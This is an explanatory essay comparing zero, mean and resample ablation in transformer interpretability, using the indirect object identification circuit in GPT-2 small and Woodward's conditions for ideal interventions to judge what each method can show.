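# Zero, Mean and Resample Ablation Compared with Ideal Interventions

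## Components, circuits and the test by ablation

Ablation is used to find out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the output of one part, and observes how the final answer changes. If the answer gets worse, the part presumably contributed to it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks do by studying their internal computations. It resembles lesion experiments in neuroscience, in which a scientist silences or destroys tissue and observes the effect on the animal. How safe the inference is depends a good deal on what replaces the original output: zeros, an average over many inputs, or a value recorded on another input. All three replacements can fall short of an ideal intervention on a cause, as the philosopher James Woodward describes it.

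### Components and the residual stream

Most work of this kind concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list that may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed the terms researchers still use to describe this process. The vector at each token position serves as a shared channel, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its result to.

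The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one, and brings over a transformed version of the information there. An MLP block applies one nonlinear function at each position separately. Both kinds can only add to what is already there, so a component "deletes" information by adding its negative.

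The stream after any layer is therefore a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector for the tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before a component reads it. For a fixed input the rescaling amounts roughly to multiplication by a constant. An ablation alters the stream and so alters the constant, which is one small way in which overwriting a single component touches all the later ones.

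Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's term without disturbing the terms already there. Terms stay in the stream, so a component's output reaches every later component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the resulting graph, in which components are nodes and an edge joins two nodes whenever the output of one can contribute to the other. A circuit is a subset of this graph hypothesized to carry out one task, and the rest of the network is its complement. The researcher chooses how fine to make the nodes. The models in that study have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts the individual neurons inside the blocks.

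### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

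The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads and follows this procedure fairly closely. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last position, where they steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Of the other four classes, two do supporting work, one pushes against the right answer, and one takes over the copying when a researcher knocks out the name mover heads. GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, but Li and Subramani also use IOI as one of six test tasks on newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

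To find which components carry the information the answer depends on, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one, which changes that information but keeps most of the original. For the sentence above, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same and the next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer singles out one person as the answer.

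Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can detect. Suppose the corrupted prompt kept John and Mary in place but had Mary buy the flowers. The right answer would change to "John", and components that track who the recipient is would behave differently on the two prompts. A component that registers only that some name has occurred twice would behave the same on both, so swapping its activation from one run into the other would change nothing. The prompt with three different names would reveal that component too. Neither prompt would reveal a component that only establishes that the next word should be a name.

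A researcher also needs a measure of the model's performance. After its last layer, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to tokens other than the two names.

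To compare an ablated model with the intact one, Miller and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, compute the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta F(x)}{\Delta M(x)}$$

$M(x)$ stands for the logits of the full model on prompt $x$, $F(x)$ for the logits of the same model with some of its activations overwritten, and $\Delta$ for the logit difference between the two names. A score of 100% means that the ablated model has the same logit difference as the full model, and a score of zero means that the difference has disappeared. Below zero, the wrong name has the higher logit. Above 100%, the right name leads by more than it does in the full model. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, the mean logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87%. The score is unaffected by changes that shift both logits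 equally, so an ablated model could score 100% while giving both names a negligible probability.

### Ablating the circuit and ablating its complement

One can test a candidate circuit by overwriting either the circuit or its complement, the rest of the network, while leaving the other intact. If the network needs the circuit, performance should collapse when the circuit is overwritten. Overwriting the complement tests whether the circuit is enough on its own, in which case performance should hold up. This second experiment measures faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, and is the source of the 87% figure.

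The 26 heads are enough for the task if the MLP blocks are left running, but not by themselves. Wang and colleagues overwrote only attention heads in their test. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which a component C combines signals from A and B. If C requires both signals, ablating either A or B breaks the behaviour, though neither is sufficient without the other. If C requires only one, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who ablated components one at a time would then rule out both, even though the behaviour fails when both are ablated together.

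The complement experiment has trouble with the same case, since A and C are enough by themselves and a perfectly faithful circuit could omit B. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when the same components are removed from both. Their own circuit passed when they chose the components at random or by class of head. It did badly when they searched for the most damaging sets, some of which made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56.

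Removing a large enough piece of any network will hurt its performance. Li and Subramani control for this by comparing the accuracy lost when they ablate a circuit with the accuracy lost when they ablate a random set of components of the same size and type. For most of their tasks, ablating the circuit lowers accuracy more. But they also ablated each task's circuit and measured performance on the other tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did with one circuit-finding method, and 5.4 points more with another. So ablating a component can lower accuracy on IOI simply because the network needs that component for nearly every task.

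Both experiments can also be run in the opposite direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and writing in activations saved from the clean run. If restoring the circuit's activations brings back the answer "Mary", the circuit was enough to restore it. Miller and colleagues point out that this test is less strict than it seems. The restored activations come from a run in which the whole network processed the clean prompt, so they may already contain information from outside the circuit. Ablating the complement during a clean run prevents this, at least if the researcher ablates edges.

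### Nodes and edges

Ablating a node overwrites a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge overwrites it for only one of them. Edge ablation is easy to implement because the stream is a sum of component outputs. To ablate the edge from component A to component B, the researcher gives B a copy of the stream with A's term replaced, and all other components read the original.

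The distinction between ablating nodes and ablating edges matters when a component can affect the output by several routes. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, A might affect the output only through B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Ablating node A gives the same result in both cases. Ablating only the direct edge from A to the output distinguishes them, because that edge carries a signal only in the second case. Wang and colleagues used a related technique to find their circuit and to learn that S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. But they measured the circuit's faithfulness by ablating nodes, and Miller and colleagues object that a circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges. Similarly, a head may belong to the circuit only at the last word of the sentence, in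 which case the test should keep or overwrite the head separately at each token position.

### What it takes to be part of a mechanism

Philosophers of neuroscience have worked on a more general version of the problem, which is how to show that part of a system belongs to the mechanism for something the system does. Carl Craver's answer, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), is called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs away when tapped on the head. If the worm no longer reverses after a certain touch-sensitive neuron is removed, that is bottom-up evidence that the neuron is part of the mechanism. If the neuron fires as an intact worm reverses after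 a tap, that is top-down evidence.

Ablation supplies only the bottom-up half of the test. The top-down half would check whether the component's activation changes between prompts that set the task and prompts that don't. An attention head might add the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Overwriting that vector might well ruin the model's performance on IOI, because later components depend on it, but the head's output doesn't vary with who bought flowers for whom. Craver's account leaves the status of a part undecided if it passes one half of the test and fails the other, so a drop in logit difference does not by itself make the head a member of the circuit. The drop also doesn't show what the head does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, since rival accounts of what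 a component does may predict the same drop.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object to mutual manipulability on the grounds that nobody can intervene cleanly on a whole to see what happens to a part, because any change to the whole is already a change to some of its parts. Craver and colleagues had tried to meet this objection by treating the phenomenon as a passage from input to output, so that the top-down experiment consists of supplying the input and watching the part. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this turns membership in a mechanism into ordinary causation. The account loses little by this when applied to a language model, where the input is a prompt, the output is a set of logits, and the open question is which components carry the effect of one to the other. The revised account from Craver and colleagues also sets a condition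 that bears directly on ablation. The states that an experimenter imposes on a part must be of the same kind as the states it takes when the phenomenon runs normally, and must fall in an overlapping range.

So it matters which state the experimenter imposes, and "remove the component" does not specify one. Later layers will read the residual stream whatever happens, and the stream will contain some vector. Striking the component's term from the sum may look like a way of imposing nothing at all. But as Wang and colleagues observe, deleting a node amounts to setting its output to zero, and zero is an arbitrary value for later components that may have come to rely on the usual one. Miller and colleagues write the ablation of everything outside a circuit $C$ as

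$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

where $a$ is an activation and $\tilde{a}$ is whatever takes its place. Until someone chooses $\tilde{a}$, there is no experiment to run.

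## What zero, mean and resample ablation put in place of an activation

Researchers mostly choose $\tilde{a}$ in one of three ways. Let $a(x)$ be the vector that a component outputs at one token position when the network runs on input $x$. Then

$$\tilde{a}_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde{a}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R}\,[a(x')], \qquad \tilde{a}_{\text{resample}} = a(x') \ \text{ with } x' \sim R$$

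$R$ is the reference distribution, the set of inputs from which the researcher takes a mean or a resampled activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. For resample ablation, the researcher draws $x'$ at random, independently of $x$. Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, which is a large part of its appeal. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call all three methods total ablations because the replacement value carries no information about the input. Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

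### A constant part and a varying part

The methods are easiest to compare if one splits the activation in two:

$$a(x) = m + d(x)$$

Here $m$ is the component's average activation and $d(x)$ is how far its activation on $x$ departs from that average, so $d(x)$ averages to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. We assume for now that the reference distribution is the same as the set of inputs under test. Zero ablation then removes both parts, while mean ablation removes $d(x)$ and keeps $m$. Resample ablation also keeps $m$, but replaces $d(x)$ with $d(x')$, the departure for another input $x'$.

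A name mover head copies a name to the output on every IOI prompt. The fact that it writes a name is constant and belongs to $m$, while the choice of name belongs to $d(x)$. Mean ablation therefore removes the particular name but, as Wang and colleagues point out, preserves the information that the head is outputting a name. After resample ablation, the head still writes a particular name, but one from another sentence. After zero ablation, it writes nothing, so later components also lose the signal that a name belongs there.

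### How far each method moves the activation

For any constant $c$ that a researcher might write in, the expected squared distance from the original activation is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a(x) - c \rVert^2 = \lVert m - c \rVert^2 + 2\,(m - c)\cdot\mathbb{E}[d(x)] + \mathbb{E}\lVert d(x) \rVert^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $d(x)$ averages to zero. The last term is the variance of the activation, added up over its coordinates; call it $V$. Setting $c = 0$ gives the distance for zero ablation, and setting $c = m$ gives the distance for mean ablation. In resample ablation the two copies of $m$ cancel:

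$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert d(x') \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(x)\cdot d(x')]$$

Since $x$ and $x'$ are independent, the last average is the product of two averages that are both zero. The expected squared distances are therefore

$$\text{zero: } \lVert m \rVert^2 + V \qquad\quad \text{mean: } V \qquad\quad \text{resample: } 2V$$

Replacing an activation with its mean moves it a smaller squared distance, on average, than replacing it with any other constant. Resampling doubles that squared distance for every component. The extra term for zero ablation ranges from zero to many times $V$, so zero ablation moves a component with a large, steady output much further than the other two methods do. The size of the term depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that accuracy losses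 under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations were very close to zero, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not.

In practice, researchers estimate $m$ from a sample. The average of $n$ independently drawn activations has variance $V/n$, so the expected squared distance between the original activation and this average is $V + V/n$. With $n = 1$ this is resample ablation, and as $n$ grows it approaches mean ablation. Miller and colleagues say the original IOI study used around seven prompts per sentence template, which would make the expected squared distance about a seventh larger than with an exact mean.

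These distances measure how far the activation moves. Changes in the output follow the same pattern if the rest of the network responds linearly to the activation, but otherwise they may not. With a linear response, mean ablation changes the output less than any other constant would, and the squared change from resampling is twice that from mean ablation. Li and Janson observe that linearity would justify using the mean in place of the real activation. When the response is strongly nonlinear, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad substitute.

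### Zero and the mean as activations

Wang and colleagues called zero arbitrary because later components may rely on $m$ as an implicit bias, meaning a constant that a layer adds to its input. Zero has no special standing, because rewriting a network without changing what it computes can change the effect of zeroing a component. Suppose one component always outputs 5 and the next computes $\max(0, a - 3)$ from it. We can rewrite this network by subtracting 5 from the first component's output and changing the second to $\max(0, a + 2)$. Both networks output 2 on every input. Zeroing the first component changes the output to 0 in the original network but leaves it at 2 in the rewritten one. Mean and resample ablation have no effect in either.

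Real attention heads allow the same trick. In Li and Janson's formula for a head, the head adds a fixed bias vector to the content of each position before taking a weighted average over positions. The weights sum to one, so the bias contributes the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. A programmer could delete this bias from the head, add that vector to the output bias shared by all the heads in the layer, and get a network with identical predictions. Zeroing the head would remove the vector from the original network but not from the edited one.

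Some units don't output zero when their input is zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes models built with sigmoid units, whose activation function maps every input to a value between 0 and 1 and returns one half for an input of zero. Setting such a unit's activation to zero therefore imitates a strongly negative input rather than no input.

The mean is at the center of a component's activations, but the component may never output it. An activation that is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half has a mean of 5, which never occurs. If a head writes one vector for "Mary" and another for "John", its mean is a blend of the two, and the network may never have had to learn how to process that blend during training. Resample ablation avoids this problem because the component did produce the replacement on some real input, though not alongside the other activations now present.

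### What the reference distribution holds constant

Researchers often choose a reference distribution that differs from the inputs under test. If the mean activation over that distribution is $m_R$, the squared distance for mean ablation is $\lVert m - m_R \rVert^2 + V$, by the formula for a constant $c$. Mean ablation then also removes information that holds throughout the test inputs but not throughout the reference inputs.

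Wang and colleagues took their mean activations from corrupted prompts with three different names. In every IOI prompt some name occurs twice, so a mean over IOI prompts would have kept the signal that a name is repeated and given the ablated model part of the answer. They also averaged within one sentence template at a time, because the same token position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another, and a mean across templates would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to preserve.

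Averaging by position can fail when prompts differ in length, as IOI prompts do. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is its own activation, so ablating that position does nothing. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Li and Subramani take their means from corrupted prompts, and when a test prompt is longer than any of these, they use an average over all positions for the extra positions.

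The choice of what to hold constant can determine whether something belongs to a circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm was fully known. At each position it outputs the proportion of previous characters that are the letter x. One of its attention heads reads the input directly and uses only the position of each token from that edge. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing and the edge is left out of the circuit, whereas zeroing it destroys the positional information and the edge is included. Neither result is a mistake, because the answer depends on whether working out positions is considered part of the task. IOI requires a similar decision about whether the circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name.

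For some tasks a good reference distribution is hard to find. Park and colleagues studied attention heads in models solving competition mathematics, where prompts vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, and have no equivalent of the IOI templates. In a pilot they mean-ablated five heads they associated with reasoning and, separately, five they associated with the base model. Both ablations lowered the score on one benchmark from about 60 to about 50. They chose zero ablation instead, as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely. That test is reasonable, but the pilot is weak grounds for preferring zero ablation to mean ablation. Ablating the two groups may have had similar effects because the reference distribution was poor, or because the groups matter about equally on that benchmark.

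### Paired patching and Gaussian noise

In paired patching the replacement is $a(\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the corrupted prompt, a minimally altered copy of $x$. The terminology is a mess. Li and Subramani call this resample ablation, and Miller and colleagues use that term interchangeably with activation patching, so a reader has to check how the researchers chose the second input. If the originals and the copies have the same mean and variance, the expected squared distance is

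$$2V - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(x)\cdot d(\hat{x})]$$

Let $V$ be the variance of a component's activation. If resample ablation takes the replacement activation from an altered version of the original prompt, the mean squared change in the activation is zero when the alteration doesn't affect the component, and $4V$ when it exactly reverses the activation's deviation from the mean. Taking the replacement from an independently drawn prompt, which may differ from the original in everything, including grammar, always gives $2V$.

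Paired patching allows a more precise comparison, but Li and Janson class it as a partial ablation because the altered copy depends on $x$, so its activation may carry information about $x$. Pairing also requires prompts that line up token by token. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so patching position by position gives most words a neighbouring word's activation.

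Adding Gaussian noise is also a partial ablation. In one version, the researcher adds random numbers to the activation, so the component passes on $a(x) + \varepsilon$. This sum still contains the original activation, and its expected squared distance from the original is the variance of the noise, which the researcher sets. In another version, the researcher adds the noise to the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts with, and so disturbs all the components at once.

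*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes a test that replaces a head's activation with noise instead of adding noise to it. The test draws the new activation from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate. This is a total ablation, and it moves the activation by $2V$, as resampling does. But a normal distribution also produces values between and beyond those the head actually takes.

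### Three components and three verdicts

This constructed example is small enough to check by hand. Each of three components has a single number as its activation, and one later function takes that number as input. A component's score is the mean squared change in the function's output when a researcher ablates the component. Components with a score above 1.5 count as part of the circuit.

| Component | Activation | Function that reads it | Zero | Mean | Resample |
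|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 6, equally often | max(0, a − 3) | 5 (member) | 1 (not) | 2 (member) |
| B | always 5 | max(0, a − 3) | 4 (member) | 0 (not) | 0 (not) |
| C | −2 or +2, equally often | absolute value of a | 4 (member) | 4 (member) | 0 (not) |

With A intact, the function outputs 1 when the activation is 4 and 3 when it is 6. Zero ablation makes the output 0, which is off by 1 or 3, so the mean squared error is 5. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, which makes the output 2. This is off by 1 in either case, so the mean squared error is 1. Resample ablation draws the original value half the time, which changes nothing, and the other value half the time, which shifts the output by 2, so the mean squared error is 2.

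B is always 5 and always leads to an output of 2. Zeroing it changes the output to 0, a squared change of 4, while mean and resample ablation both replace it with 5 and have no effect. C is either −2 or +2, but it also always leads to an output of 2 because the function discards the sign. Its mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same operation and both score 4. Resample ablation replaces C with −2 or +2, so the output stays at 2.

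Zero and mean ablation give different verdicts on A and B, zero and resample ablation on B and C, and mean and resample ablation on A and C. The disagreement over A depends on the threshold, since all three methods would admit A if the threshold were below 1. The verdicts on B and C do not change at any threshold between 0 and 4, and those two components are enough to make every pair of methods disagree.

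On A, mean and resample ablation differ only by the factor of two derived earlier, because the function is linear between 4 and 6. On B, zero ablation reveals a constant that the function depends on and that the other methods leave unchanged. Resampling C moves its activation by an average squared distance of 8, against 4 for the other methods, but does not change the output. Zero and mean ablation set C to a value it never takes, and the function then returns a result it never otherwise returns. Resampling is the better method here for finding components that carry information about the input, and it excludes C. Someone who wants to know what keeps the output at 2 has reason to include both B and C.

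The other procedures give different results. Under paired patching, the score for A could range from 0, if the altered prompt never changes A's activation, to 4, if it always does. A Gaussian replacement with matching mean and variance would give C a score of about 1.6, just enough to make it a member.

### Overwriting the wrong numbers

All these formulas assume that the researcher overwrites the component they meant to overwrite. With attention heads this is easy to get wrong. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard expression for the output of a layer's attention heads, which one can expand into a sum:

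$$\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \ldots, \mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{head}_i\,W^O_i$$

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix $W^O$, where the 64 rows that apply to head $i$ are written $W^O_i$. The result is another list of 768 numbers, which is added to the residual stream. Each number in the first list comes from a single head, while each number in the result can include contributions from all 12.

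Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that "zeroed a head" by overwriting 64 consecutive numbers in the attention block's output. The slice has the right length and the program runs without an error, but the block has already applied the output matrix by then. The code therefore deletes a twelfth of every head's output and leaves most of the intended head's contribution intact. To ablate one head, the programmer has to zero its 64 numbers before the block applies that matrix.

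Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang measured how much ablating each head lowered the log-probability of the right word. Across the heads, the drops from the faulty version and the correct one had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads with the largest drops under each version did not overlap. Noise in the correct version can't explain this, since its rankings of the heads on two separate halves of the data were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

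Huang calls the faulty version a natural way to write the ablation but does not estimate how many published results it affects. Huang ran only zero ablation, but a mean or resampled activation written into the same slice would miss the head for the same reason. The mistake is easy to catch with an automatic test like the one in Huang's code, which checks that the intervention changes only the requested head's values in the input to the output matrix and that the original output returns once the intervention is removed.

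## Woodward's ideal intervention compared with ablation, condition by condition

Even when the code overwrites the right numbers, a researcher may misinterpret the resulting change in the output. James Woodward's theory of causation is a useful standard for judging this because it defines causes by the results of experiments. In his theory, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver's test for membership in a mechanism also requires manipulations to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense.

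### The four conditions

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, illustrates the problem with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two are correlated, although the reading doesn't affect the weather. An experimenter could show this by using a random number generator to choose a high or low reading and nailing the dial there. Storms would still depend on the pressure but would no longer be correlated with the reading.

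Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, quotes the general conditions from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Slightly reworded, $I$ is an intervention variable for $X$ with respect to $Y$ if

1. $I$ causes $X$;
2. $I$ acts as a switch for the other causes of $X$, so that $X$ stops depending on them;
3. every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$;
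4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ whose influence bypasses $X$.

The experimenter's hand moves the barometer's dial (condition 1), and the nail stops the pressure from moving it back (condition 2). Hammering has no effect on the weather except, possibly, through the reading (condition 3), and the random numbers are independent of the pressure (condition 4). An experimenter who looked at the sky before choosing each reading would fail only condition 4. The dial would then still predict storms, and the experimenter could easily conclude that it causes them.

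Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism*, shows how conditions 3 and 4 can fail in a test of a painkiller. If patients take the tablet with a glass of water, the water may relieve a headache caused by dehydration, so the treatment affects the headache by a route that bypasses the drug. If they come in from the sun to an air-conditioned room to take the tablet, taking the drug coincides with a second possible cause of recovery, the cooler room.

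Condition 3 allows intermediate steps. Woodward considers a drug that cures patients by killing a bacterium. Giving the drug affects recovery through the bacterium, which isn't a flaw in the trial because that is how the drug works.

### Direct causes

Woodward uses interventions to define direct causes. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ (or the probabilities of its values) while every other variable in the set stays fixed.

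Edge ablation comes close to this definition because it changes one term in the later component's input and leaves the others unchanged, including those from components in between. If the later component's output changes, the earlier component is a direct cause of it. Ablating the whole node measures the combined effect of all routes, which can be zero even for a direct cause. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case in which $X$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $Z$, and the two effects cancel. Similarly, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 2 through a later head would appear to have no effect in a node ablation.

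Li and Janson call patching an edge more surgical than patching a component, because only one later component receives the new value. The two are equally surgical by Woodward's conditions, since they intervene on different variables. Patching a component intervenes on its output, while patching an edge intervenes on that output as received by a particular later component.

Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which other variables are in the graph. One head may affect another directly in a graph of heads and MLP blocks, but only indirectly in a graph that includes individual neurons. Baumgartner stresses that the choice of variables does not affect what counts as an intervention. A confounder spoils an experiment even if the researcher left it out of the graph.

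The definition requires only that *some* possible intervention change $Y$. As Hoffmann-Kolss explains, one positive result is therefore enough to establish a cause, but one negative result doesn't rule it out, because a different intervention might have changed $Y$. So if zero ablation of a component changes the output and resample ablation doesn't, the results need not conflict. The component may be a cause that makes a difference only at some values.

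### Invariance and background conditions

Few causal relations hold for all values of the cause. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, gives the example of an equation that predicts a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may be accurate for modest changes in either, but it will certainly fail for very large ones. It will also fail if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it still holds under some range of interventions on its variables. Too much water takes the cause, $X$, out of that range. Heating the plant changes the background conditions, which are the states of everything other than $X$ on which $X$'s effect depends.

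A relation can hold across many background conditions without being causal. In Woodward's example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. This would still be true if Mars were in a different position, but putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. Similarly, a head might attend to the indirect object on thousands of varied prompts without influencing the answer. Only an intervention on the head can show whether anything depends on this pattern.

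The size of an effect is relative too. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article defines the causal effect of a change in $X$ from $v'$ to $v$, under background conditions $b$, as

$$Y_{do(X=v),\,b} - Y_{do(X=v'),\,b}$$

Here $v'$ is the original activation and $v$ is the replacement value, which depends on the ablation method. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the effects of ablation when the output responds linearly to a component, with coefficient $\beta$. Patching in the component's value from another input changes the output by $\beta(v - v')$, and removing the component changes it by $-\beta v'$.

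Mean ablation fits the same pattern. For an activation that is a single number, the three changes are

$$\text{zero: } -\beta\,a(x) \qquad \text{mean: } \beta\,(m - a(x)) \qquad \text{resample: } \beta\,(a(x') - a(x))$$

Dividing each method's effect by the change in the activation gives $\beta$ every time. Woodward makes the same point about a plant, whose change in height per unit of water is stable. The three methods can therefore produce very different damage even when the underlying causal relation is the same. The differences become interesting when the effect per unit of change differs too.

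### The conditions applied to each method

Let $X$ be a component's activation at the token positions under study, $Y$ the logit difference, and $I$ the code that overwrites the activation, together with the rule for choosing the replacement. The conclusions below come from applying Woodward's conditions to how each procedure works, not from an experiment.

| Procedure | 1. Causes a change in X | 2. Switches off X's other causes | 3. Reaches Y only through X | 4. Independent of Y's other causes |
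|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Yes, unless X is already zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean ablation | Yes, unless X already equals the mean | Yes | Yes | Yes, among prompts that share a mean |
| Resample ablation | Yes, unless the draw repeats the original value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paired patching | Only if the altered words affect X | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise added to the activation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
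| Noise added to the token embeddings | Usually | No | No | No |

The qualifications about condition 1 matter because Woodward's 2000 version of the conditions requires the new value of $X$ to differ from the old one. In the three-component example, B always outputs 5, so mean and resample ablation replace 5 with 5 and don't test whether the output depends on B. Only zero ablation tests this. The same holds for the constant part of any activation if the reference distribution matches the test inputs.

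Overwriting fully meets condition 2, because the code discards whatever value the prompt and the earlier layers would have given the activation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls replacing a mechanism with a constant a hard intervention, and within a single run all the total ablations are hard interventions. Adding noise is not a hard intervention, because the original activation is still part of the sum and still varies with the prompt.

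Condition 3 requires the code to overwrite the right numbers, which it did not do in the faulty head ablations that Huang audited. The experiment must also match the claim. A head outputs a vector at every token position. If the claim is about its output at the last position but the code overwrites its output at all positions, the intervention can also affect the answer through the earlier positions, bypassing $X$.

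Zero and a single mean are the same for every prompt, so they are independent of everything else in the network. Wang and colleagues instead computed a separate mean for each sentence template, and the template also affects the answer through other components. Condition 4 therefore holds within each template but not across templates, as in a clinical trial that assigns treatments at random within each hospital but in proportions that differ between hospitals. Comparisons between prompts from the same template are still sound.

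When a whole complement is ablated by resampling, the replacements can all come from one second prompt or be drawn separately. Using one prompt changes the components outside the circuit together, which is fine for testing the complement as a unit but can't show what each component contributes. Separate draws make the individual interventions independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article requires when an experimenter fixes several variables at once. However, they also combine activations from many unrelated sentences in one run.

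### How much paired patching loses by failing condition 4

In paired patching, the replacement activation depends on the original prompt, which also affects the answer through every other component, so paired patching fails condition 4 if the condition is read literally.

Suppose $Y$ depends only on another component $Z$, while $X$ tends to be high when $Z$ is high, and the altered copies mostly preserve this tendency. High values of $X$ would then go with high values of $Y$ across all the patched runs. A researcher who looked only at those runs could wrongly conclude that $X$ affects $Y$, just as an experimenter who checks the sky before setting a barometer could wrongly conclude that the barometer affects the weather.

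In practice, researchers compare each patched run of a language model with the clean run on the same prompt, changing only one activation. $Z$ has the same value in both runs unless $X$ influences it, so the difference in $Y$ is correctly zero. A medical trial can't make this comparison because, as Woodward observes, nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. The trial instead needs two groups that don't differ in any other relevant way.

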